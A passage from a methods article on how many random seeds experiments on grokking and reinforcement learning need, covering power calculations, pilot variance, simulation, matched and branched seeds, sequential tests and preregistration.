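n per arm = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Detecting a fall from 90% to 60% takes 29 runs per arm, and detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes 197. The approximation is poor when few runs fail. For these sparse tables, Krishnamachari recommends Fisher's exact test, which needs about 38 runs per arm to detect the fall from 90% to 60%.

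Ten runs per arm can reveal only drastic changes. Even if all ten control runs learn, at least five treated runs have to fail to learn for Fisher's test to give p < 0.05. If nine control runs learn, at least seven treated runs have to fail.

Scoring each run as a success or a failure also adds noise. Reveron-Fonseca counted a task as acquired when a network succeeded in at least 24 of 32 trials at two checkpoints in a row. A network with a true success rate of 80% would fall short at any one checkpoint about 17% of the time. When Reveron-Fonseca retested the saved checkpoints with new random numbers, the verdict changed for eight of the 30 networks with memory. Overall, 76% of the variance in these verdicts came from the testing rather than the seeds.

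Comparing the verdict therefore takes many seeds. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of seeds that acquired the task would take 93 matched seeds, compared with 11 for the same difference in final success rate. For 5-point differences, the numbers are 369 and 43. Testing each checkpoint three times would reduce the 93 to 46 and take far less compute than training another 47 seeds in each arm. It would barely help with final success rate, because most of the variation there is between seeds.

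These figures come from a single task, and the two kinds of 10-point difference aren't equivalent. Still, a study of abrupt learning should test more thoroughly around the threshold before running more seeds, especially if scores stay close to it instead of jumping past it.

### Seed counts in reinforcement learning

In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two sets of five runs on a simulated running robot and found a significant difference (p = 0.031), even though both sets used the same algorithm with identical code and settings.

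Colas and colleagues measured how often statistical tests find a difference by chance. They took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two groups from them and tested for a difference. With five runs per group, a bootstrap test found a difference about 10% of the time, twice the intended rate. Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal variances, found one slightly more than 5% of the time, perhaps because the scores seemed to form two clusters. They recommend Welch's test and advise against the bootstrap test with fewer than 20 runs.

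Another example compares two versions of an algorithm that explore in different ways. Five seeds per version gave a difference of 1,382 points with a two-sided p-value of 0.10. The calculated power was 49% with five seeds per version and 81% with ten, but these percentages match a one-sided test. A two-sided test would need about 13 seeds per version for similar power.

The same arithmetic applies to language models. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, uses the formula

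n per arm = 2 × 2.80² × σ² / Δ²,

where Δ is the difference in final score and σ is the standard deviation of the score between seeds. Verma measured a σ of about 5 percentage points.

| Gain in score | Seeds per arm |
| --- | --- |
| 5 points | 16 |
| 3 points | 44 |
| 2 points | 99 |

With three seeds per arm, the chance of detecting a 5-point gain would be about 16%. Verma concludes that most reported small gains would not pass this check. He also retracted his earlier claim that a compressed model trained as well as the full-precision one, because it was based on a single seed.

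These numbers apply to final scores at one σ. Far fewer seeds would be enough if final scores varied as little between seeds as Zheng and colleagues found. Verma also warns against estimating σ from the variation between checkpoints of one run or between questions in a test, which can be much smaller than the variation between seeds and would make the required number of seeds look too low.

Lowering σ can be as effective as adding seeds. In one of Verma's comparisons, σ was about a third as large with the compressed model, which cut the number of seeds required from 56 to about 7. If either σ was estimated from only a few seeds, some of that difference could be due to chance.

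Verma accepts single-seed results for some quantities, such as the speed of generating text, where measurements over many prompts show how much the result could vary. But a single run doesn't show how much onsets vary between seeds.

### Why a small pilot misjudges the spread

Researchers usually estimate σ by running a few seeds first. But the required number of seeds depends on σ², so errors in the estimate have a large effect. Suppose a pilot of control runs gives an estimate of σ = 0.33, so that detecting a 50% delay seems to need 11 runs per arm. The table shows the range of runs that may actually be needed, based on the pilot's 95% interval for σ.

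| Seeds in the pilot | Runs per arm that may really be needed |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 to 411 |
| 5 | 4 to 86 |
| 10 | 5 to 35 |
| 20 | 6 to 22 |

Small pilots also underestimate σ more often than they overestimate it. With five runs, the average estimate is about 6% too low, and Colas and colleagues show that an estimate 40% too low is not unusual. In their example, a researcher with that estimate would plan for seven seeds when 17 are needed, and would miss the effect more than half the time. They recommend at least 20 pilot seeds and a larger final sample than the formula gives. Krishnamachari suggests a pilot of about ten, which takes less compute but leaves a lot of uncertainty about σ.

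A single late run shows why this happens. For one setup, *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* lists the onsets of five seeds: 9,200, 11,300, 12,000, 12,300 and 26,500 steps. Their σ is 0.40, so detecting a 50% delay needs 16 runs per arm. Without the slowest seed, σ would be 0.13 and the formula would give two per arm. A pilot of four seeds could easily have missed the slow one.

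The typical onset is also uncertain. In the reward-hacking data of Deng and colleagues, five runs missed the median by 23.5% on average. It is therefore safer to plan for a σ in the upper part of its plausible range, or to use control runs from earlier experiments with the same setup.

### Simulating the whole experiment

The formulas don't cover an experiment with a long tail of learning times, a fixed horizon and some runs that never learn. Simulation can handle all three by generating many artificial experiments with a known effect and counting how often the planned test detects it. In the pseudocode below, `never` is the share of runs in each arm that never learn, and `gap` is the distance between checkpoints.

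```
function power(n, median, sigma, ratio, never, horizon, gap):
    detections = 0
    repeat 10,000 times:
        data = empty list
        for arm in [control, treated]:
            repeat n times:
                if uniform(0, 1) < never[arm]:
                    onset = infinity
                else:
                    onset = median * exp(sigma * draw())
                    if arm is treated:
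                        onset = onset * ratio
                    onset = round onset up to a multiple of gap
                learned = (onset <= horizon)
                time = min(onset, horizon)
                add (arm, time, learned) to data
        if p_value(planned_test, data) < 0.05:
            detections = detections + 1
    return detections / 10,000
```

For log-normal onsets, `draw()` returns a standard normal number. For a longer tail, it can return one from a t-distribution with few degrees of freedom. Another option, with enough real control runs, is to sample their onsets at random. This preserves any late cluster but can't produce an onset later than the latest observed. Setting `ratio` to 1 and raising `never` in the treated arm simulates a loss of learners without a delay.

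The first simulation should include no effect, with a ratio of 1 and the same never-learning share in both arms. The test should give a positive result at most about 5% of the time. If it does so 10% of the time, as the bootstrap test did for Colas and colleagues, some of its apparent power comes from excess false alarms. With 10,000 repetitions, an estimated power of 80% has a standard error of only about 0.4 percentage points.

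A shorter horizon reduces the number of transitions observed. Suppose control onsets have a median of 10,000 steps and σ = 0.33, the intervention delays every onset by 50%, and each arm has 11 runs. With a horizon of 15,000 steps, about 15 of the 22 runs will transition on average. With a horizon of 12,000 steps, about 11 will, or about 8 if 20% of runs in both arms never learn. The simulation shows how these losses affect the power of the chosen test.

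The simulation should cover several values of σ and several tails, because the accuracy of its answer depends on those guesses. The plan should also state in advance which runs the analysis will exclude. Krishnamachari advises never excluding a run because of its outcome and reporting the number of excluded runs and the results with and without them.

### What could ten seeds have detected?

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* is a useful test case because it tests its intervention in both a small and a larger experiment. The paper proposes that grokking follows a fall in spectral entropy, which measures how evenly the variation in a network's internal representations is spread over different directions. The intervention described earlier was meant to prevent this fall by mixing in 10% of another example's representation at every training step. The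 task was addition modulo 97, with runs of up to 50,000 steps.

| Arm | Grokked | Mean onset of those runs | Reported delay | Reported p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 10 of 10 | 14,360 | | |
| Mixing | 10 of 10 | 19,420 | 5,020 | 0.044 |
| Mixing with controlled norm | 28 of 30 | 22,664 | 8,304 | 0.00005 |

The p-values come from one-sided Mann–Whitney tests, so the 0.044 would be about 0.09 in a two-sided test. A one-sided test is defensible if the researchers chose the direction beforehand, and the theory does predict a delay. But mixing could also have made the network generalise sooner, which would have been an interesting result too. Krishnamachari's default of a two-sided test therefore seems right here, and by that standard the first experiment is inconclusive.

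The reported effect size is 0.70 standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of about 7,200 steps. An ordinary 95% interval for the delay would then run from about −1,700 to 11,800 steps. The baseline arm's published interval implies a standard deviation of only about 4,000 steps. If both figures are right, onsets varied about twice as much in the mixing arm as in the baseline arm, and a few very late runs may account for much of the average delay.

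With ten seeds per arm, a two-sided t-test has 80% power only for effects of at least 1.3 standard deviations, or about 9,500 steps here. On the log scale, where the five listed seeds have a σ of 0.40, the smallest delay it can reliably detect is similar, at about 70%, or 10,000 steps for this baseline. If the true delay were 5,020 steps, ten seeds per arm would give about 32% power, and reaching 80% would take about 33 per arm.

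Low power also inflates the estimates that reach significance. At this spread, the observed difference would have to exceed about 6,700 steps to be significant in a two-sided t-test. So if the true delay were 5,000 steps, every significant estimate of a delay would be at least a third too large.

The experiment with 30 seeds gives much stronger evidence of a delay, and its p-value remains tiny when doubled for a two-sided test. But it compares those 30 runs with the same ten baseline runs, and the baseline needed more seeds too. Comparing 30 runs with ten is about as informative as comparing 15 with 15, and adding more treated runs could never make it more informative than comparing 20 with 20.

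Setting the onset time of the two unfinished runs to the horizon raises this arm's mean to about 24,500 steps and the difference in restricted mean onset time to about 10,100 steps. The reported delay is smaller because it excludes those runs, so the conclusion that this arm learned later doesn't depend on the exclusion.

The larger experiment doesn't show whether mixing alone causes the delay, because it also rescaled the weights to follow the baseline's norm during training. No arm used rescaling without mixing, so some of the 8,304-step delay could come from rescaling or from the combination of the two. More seeds in the existing arms would measure the combined effect more precisely, but separating the effects of mixing and rescaling requires another arm.

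## Which designs need fewer seeds?

The seed counts in the previous section assume that the runs in one arm are independent of the runs in the other. An experiment can need far fewer seeds if each treated run is paired with a control run that started out identical, because much of the chance variation then affects both runs and cancels out. Researchers can also use fewer seeds by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough, if the test accounts for repeated looks at the data.

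### Matched seeds

In a matched experiment, each seed gives both arms the same initial weights, data split and batch order. The table shows invented onsets for six seeds, in thousands of steps.

| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 6 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 17 | 24 |
| Treated | 8 | 9 | 13 | 15 | 22 | 27 |
| Difference | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The onsets vary so much within each arm that an unpaired t-test gives p = 0.53. A paired t-test uses only the six differences, which average about 2,700 steps with a standard deviation of 1,400, and gives p = 0.005. A permutation test that swaps labels within pairs gives p = 0.03, the smallest value possible with six pairs.

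How much matching helps depends on ρ, the correlation between the two outcomes of the same seed. As Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, explains, the average difference over n pairs has variance

(σ₀² + σ₁² − 2ρσ₀σ₁) / n,

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations in the two arms. If they are equal, matching multiplies the number of seeds needed by 1 − ρ. The table applies this to the earlier example of a 25% delay with σ = 0.33.

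| Correlation between partners | Pairs needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 35 |
| 0.23 | 27 |
| 0.58 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 4 |

The last figure is too optimistic, because a two-sided permutation test needs at least six pairs to reach p < 0.05.

Sharma measured the correlation in a simulated economy of 100 households, where a learned government policy could or could not pay a basic income. With 22 seeds, the correlation ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the outcome and the policy's objective. For one objective, ignoring the matching made the interval for the effect on output per head ten times as wide.

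Other systems show no such gain. In the navigation task described earlier, Reveron-Fonseca trained a network with memory and one without on the same 30 seeds. The published spreads imply that their final success rates were almost uncorrelated. The two networks differ in size, so the same seed gave them different initial weights, as it did for the models of Zhao and colleagues.

If the correlation is zero, a paired analysis loses a little precision in small experiments because it estimates the spread from fewer independent quantities. With five pairs, the interval from a paired t-test is typically narrower than the unpaired one only if the correlation is above about 0.3. If the correlation is negative, matching makes the estimate itself less precise.

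### Analysing pairs with unfinished runs

A paired t-test on onset times fails if any run has no onset. The difference in restricted mean onset time still works, and calculating its standard error from within-pair differences accounts for the matching.

The stratified log-rank test, described earlier for hospitals and data splits, becomes very simple if each group is a single pair. Two runs are waiting before the first onset in the pair, so the expected number of control onsets is ½ and the variance is ¼. After that onset only one run is left, and it adds nothing. If the control run learns first in a pairs and the treated run in b pairs, the statistic is

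χ² = (a − b)² / (a + b).

For example, if the control run learns first in nine of ten pairs, χ² is 6.4 and p = 0.01. The exact version, a sign test, gives p = 0.02. Pairs in which neither run learns don't affect the result. The result is also the same whether the second run learned 100 steps later or never, so grouping runs by data split is better when each split has several seeds.

McNemar's test applies the same formula to whether a run learned at all by the horizon. Here, a and b count the seeds that learned in only one arm. The exact version is conservative in small samples, and Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, prefer a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. If five seeds learn only in the control arm and none only in the treated arm, the exact p-value is 0.06 and the mid-p value is 0.03.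 A plan should name the version in advance, since the choice can determine whether a small experiment's result is significant.

### What rounding errors do to a match

The largest matched experiment on grokking compared runs that differed only in the number of processor threads, which should make no difference. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Yoshiyuki Ootani trained an 11,856-parameter language model to add two digits modulo 10, running each of 300 seeds once on one thread and once on four. The number of threads changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. A run counted as grokked if its best accuracy on held-out sums reached 70%.

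| | Grokked with four threads | Did not grok with four threads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grokked with one thread | 53 | 21 |
| Did not grok with one thread | 28 | 198 |

The totals were similar, with 74 seeds grokking on one thread and 81 on four, but 49 seeds changed outcome. Of these, 21 grokked only on one thread and 28 only on four. McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.39, and the 95% interval for the difference (one thread minus four) runs from −6.9 to +2.2 percentage points. Runs with four and sixteen threads were identical on every seed, which confirms that nothing else varied.

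The table is also enough to calculate the correlation within pairs:

ρ = (53 × 198 − 21 × 28) / √(74 × 226 × 81 × 219) ≈ 0.58.

With this correlation, a matched experiment needs about 42% as many seeds as an unmatched one. In this case 49 seeds changed their outcome, but about 115 would have if the two outcomes of a seed had been unrelated.

Ootani also compared a CPU with a GPU on 100 seeds, using stronger weight decay. The totals that grokked were similar, at 86 and 85, but 19 seeds changed their outcome. That percentage is similar to the thread experiment's, but because most seeds grokked under these settings, even unrelated outcomes would have differed in only about 25 seeds. The correlation between outcomes is about 0.23, so matching would save less than a quarter of the seeds. Running the control arm on one kind of hardware and the treated arm on another could lose much of the benefit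 of matching.

These correlations describe whether a run grokked, not when, and they depend on the threshold. With thresholds from 60% to 80%, 45 to 62 seeds changed outcome in the thread experiment and 8 to 23 in the hardware experiment. All runs started from the same pretrained weights, so the seed determined the data split and batch order but not the initialisation.

Three early findings did not hold up under Ootani's controls. Changing the thread count seemed to cut the grokking rate from 95% to 55%, and using a GPU seemed to cut it from 95% to 45%, but the matched experiments showed neither drop. The third finding was an apparent "capability wall", in which 0 of 10 seeds learned a harder task with four inputs. Ootani calls all three findings seed confounds, but that doesn't explain the third, because all ten seeds failed. Those runs had trained on about 8% of the possible inputs, and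 with 30% all ten seeds learned the task, so running more seeds at the original setting would only have made the false conclusion seem more certain.

### Why a real intervention may weaken the match

A change in rounding is about the smallest difference two runs can have. A real intervention usually changes training much more, so the paired runs may have less in common. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied networks during training, slightly changed one copy and trained both on identical batches. Changing a single weight early in training led the copies to different solutions, but the same change made later did not.

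Partners can reach different solutions and still have similar onsets. For example, if a particular data split makes a task hard, both may learn late even though their weights end up far apart. Kwok and colleagues compared the final networks rather than onset times, so their result explains how a match can fail but doesn't predict the correlation between partners' onset times.

The correlation therefore has to be estimated from pilot pairs trained with the actual intervention, and a small pilot gives an imprecise estimate. If the true correlation is 0.58, ten pairs could easily give an estimate from about −0.1 to 0.9. It is safer to choose the number of seeds assuming a low correlation. Matching is still worth doing because it usually requires no extra training.

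### Branching from a checkpoint

In a branching design, the researcher trains one network to a checkpoint, copies it, intervenes in one copy and continues training both. The paired runs are identical up to the checkpoint, and if it comes after the sensitive early phase, they should also stay more alike afterward.

A copy of a training run needs the weights, the optimiser's running averages of past gradients, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data. The simplest way to check a copy is to continue it without intervening and see whether it reproduces the original run. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes an experiment that paused runs at step 5,000 and rotated the networks' representations of their inputs towards the arrangement expected after grokking. Copies resumed without a rotation reproduced the original runs step for step. Another control moved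 the representations by the same amount in a different direction, to test whether any disturbance of that size would shift the onset of grokking.

If training uses random batches, each pair of branches should also share its batches. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) continued each checkpoint three times, each time with a new batch sequence. Within each repeat, a control branch and a branch whose weight decay was tripled for 200 steps trained on the same batches. The repeats measure how much the effect of the change depends on the batches after the checkpoint. The sequences also differed between checkpoints, because reusing them would have made the checkpoints' results less independent.

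Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, used branching on a much larger scale. They started branches from saved states 25 epochs apart, raised or lowered weight decay for 500 epochs, then restored it and recorded when each branch generalised. They tried ten changes to weight decay at each state, for a total of 239,260 branches from 70 original runs on three tasks.

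Early in the plateau, the size and direction of the change in weight decay had no consistent relation to the shift in onset. Later, while held-out accuracy was still at chance, stronger weight decay made the onset earlier, weaker weight decay made it later, and larger changes had larger effects. On the main task, this pattern appeared roughly 4,000 epochs before the original run reached 90% accuracy. An experiment that compared the arms only from the start of training could not have found this.

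Branching also saves compute when several interventions start from the same state. Suppose a network would learn at step 9,000, and the researcher wants to compare a control with ten interventions that start at step 5,000. If all the runs learn at about the same time, eleven full runs would take 99,000 steps, while one shared beginning and eleven branches would take 49,000. Branching can't test interventions that must act from the start, such as a different initialisation.

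The number of original networks still limits the conclusion. Lin and Wang calculated their intervals by resampling whole runs, so the sample size on the main task was 30, not 81,190.

### What screening costs

In Lin and Wang's main task, a network had to classify whether two numbers had the same parity (both even or both odd). They trained 1,000 networks, of which only 177 reached 95% held-out accuracy by the end. To qualify for analysis, these runs also needed a gap of at least 5,000 epochs between fitting the training data and reaching 60% held-out accuracy, followed by a quick rise. Of the 105 that qualified, Lin and Wang analysed the first 30 by seed number.

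Screening ensures that every run has a long plateau to probe and a clear onset to measure. But the results describe only the kind of run that qualified, which made up 10.5% of the original sample and, on the second task, only 24 of 508 runs. The results don't show whether more weight decay would have helped the 823 networks that fell short of 95%, which might matter more in practice.

The third task needed no screening, and the same pattern appeared in all of the first 16 seeds. Screening therefore probably didn't create the pattern, but we don't know how the rejected runs on the other tasks would have responded.

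Selecting runs by their untreated outcome can also bias comparisons between treated and untreated runs. Suppose one seed in ten groks, mostly by luck, and the researcher keeps only those seeds. Any early disturbance then re-randomizes their outcomes, so many will fail to grok even if the intervention is harmless. Comparing different interventions from the same checkpoint avoids much of this bias, because they all start from the same selected run. Lin and Wang's strongest result, the ordering by size and direction of the change, is a comparison of this kind.

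Some branches did not reach the accuracy threshold within 40,000 epochs. Lin and Wang treated those results as missing, and left a starting point out of their measure of ordering if the result for any of the five changes in the same direction was missing. A right-censored analysis could have kept these branches, which may include the longest delays.

### Randomising the starting time

A researcher who can do only a few runs can give every run the intervention and randomise when it begins. If each of N runs has K possible starting times, there are K^N equally likely schedules. Three runs with ten possible starting times each give 1,000 schedules, so a one-sided p-value can be as low as 0.001, compared with a minimum of 0.125 for three matched pairs.

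*Randomization inference on cell effects under absorbing treatment onset* shows that the power of such a test depends on the number of possible starting times rather than the length of the series. The design suits a quantity measured throughout training, such as the loss on relevant examples. It is less useful for an onset, which happens once per run and may come before the intervention starts. A significant result also means only that there was an effect at some point in some run. Estimating its size requires also assuming that the effect doesn't depend on how long the intervention has lasted, which is hard to believe when changes to a network's weights accumulate.

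### Adding seeds after looking at the results

Researchers often run five seeds, find p = 0.08 and add five more, which raises the false alarm rate of an ordinary test. If there is no effect and a researcher tests after each of five equal batches, stopping at the first p < 0.05, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%.

Group-sequential tests let researchers check the results several times as seeds are added, by requiring stronger evidence at each check than a single test would. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) builds such a test for reinforcement learning from permutation tests. In its example, each algorithm gets five seeds at a time, up to a maximum of 30. On the simulated running robot, five seeds were enough to separate two algorithms, SAC and PPO. On the hopping robot, ten seeds separated SAC from two other algorithms, but 30 were not enough to separate it from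 PPO. The paper reports that SAC and PPO "perform equally", but failing to detect a difference doesn't establish that they do.

The log-rank test also has group-sequential versions. *The Safe Logrank Test* (ter Schure, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) compares how many events different designs need for 80% power to detect a hazard ratio of 0.7 in a one-sided test. An ordinary test with a single look at the data needs 195. With ten looks, the O'Brien–Fleming method, which requires very strong evidence at early looks, needs at most 205. The Pocock method, which applies the same threshold at every look, needs up to 245. Both methods can stop much sooner if the effect is large, but the researcher has to fix the maximum number of events in advance.

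The "safe" test in the paper's title removes this maximum. The researcher picks a hazard ratio r in advance and keeps a running score that starts at 1. If n₀ control runs and n₁ treated runs are still waiting, each onset in the control arm multiplies the score by

(n₀ + n₁) / (n₀ + r n₁),

and each onset in the treated arm multiplies it by r times that amount. These factors compare how probable the onset was under a hazard ratio of r with how probable it was under no effect. If there is no effect, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the researcher looks.

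In the earlier example with six control runs and six treated runs, r = ⅓ gives a factor of 12/8 = 1.5 for the first onset. The score peaks at 4.6 and ends at 3.3, far short of 20. The researcher can run a new batch and multiply the two scores. If the second batch scores 7, the product is about 23, which is enough evidence. Each batch should have its own score, because the calculation takes onsets in order of training step, and runs added later would disturb that order.

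This test also works with one matched pair at a time. With r = ⅓, a pair multiplies the score by 1.5 if the control run learns first and by 0.5 if the treated run does. The experiment would end if the control run learned first in eight pairs in a row. If the control run has a 75% chance of learning first in each pair, the test takes about 24 pairs on average, close to the number a one-sided sign test with a fixed sample needs for 80% power.

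An experiment can, by chance, run much longer than average. Ter Schure and colleagues found that the safe test needs a larger maximum number of events than the alternatives to guarantee 80% power, although its average number is about the same as the ordinary log-rank test's or lower. Stopping as soon as the result is significant also tends to exaggerate the effect, so the report should give a confidence interval designed for repeated looks at the data.

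### Positive controls

A positive control is an intervention that should have an effect. If it has none, a null result for another intervention means little. Ootani used weight decay as the positive control. The grokking rate was 20% without weight decay, 90% at 0.1, and 0% at 1.0. This shows that the experiment could detect very large changes, but the evidence against a modest effect of thread count comes from the 300 pairs and their narrow interval.

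A positive control must also be able to fail. In *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, Opus and Lu (2026) tested whether the weights of independently trained networks become more or less alike when the networks grok. Two networks can have equivalent hidden units in a different order, so their code first reordered the units. It moved the weights but not the biases, the constants that each unit adds to its input, and this changed what the network computed. As a check, they scrambled a network and restored it with the same code. The check passed perfectly because restoring the network undid the error made when scrambling it. Comparing the network's outputs before and after reordering would have exposed the error.

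### Fixing the plan in advance

A plan for a study of timing should specify the onset criterion, the horizon, the main test, how to treat diverged runs, and either the number of seeds or a stopping rule. Opus and Lu registered a detailed plan before their 64 networks finished training, but had to downgrade the study to exploratory.

The faulty reordering was only one reason. Their plan required 32-bit and 64-bit calculations to agree within one part in a million, although ordinary rounding would produce errors dozens of times larger. Every pair of networks failed this requirement, so the registered verdict was "undetermined". They then added a more sensible criterion but labelled it exploratory, because they had already seen the data. They had also skipped several planned controls and a power calculation. When they later ran the power calculation, it showed that their main test had no power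 to detect any of the simulated changes, so its null result was uninformative.

In one configuration, 11 of 16 networks grokked, at epochs 28,861 to 37,838, before training stopped at the 40,000-epoch horizon. Opus and Lu suspected that some of the other five would have grokked with more training, but they didn't extend those runs because the plan didn't allow it. A plan can avoid this problem with a rule such as "if more than two runs in either arm are unfinished, extend every unfinished run to twice the horizon".

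Registering in advance how large an effect would count as support also helps. Reveron-Fonseca had required the network with memory to beat, by at least 15 percentage points, a memory-free network of equal size that received the time step as an extra input. The difference was statistically significant (corrected p = 0.04) but only 3.3 points, so the verdict was "not supported". Reveron-Fonseca put networks added after an early look at the data in a separate exploratory group.

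Sometimes the first few seeds suggest a better criterion. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), three seeds suggested a test based on the hazard. The researchers finalized the test before running the other 17 seeds and later repeated it on a second model. They describe it as developed on preliminary data, not as preregistered. In a small experiment, leaving the first seeds out of the final test is a simple way to separate the data used to choose the criterion from the data used to test it.

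*Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists all 42 of its registered predictions, of which 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored because a measurement or intervention had not worked as required. The researchers also trained three more seeds with identical settings and left the results unexamined so they could test later predictions on runs that had not influenced them.
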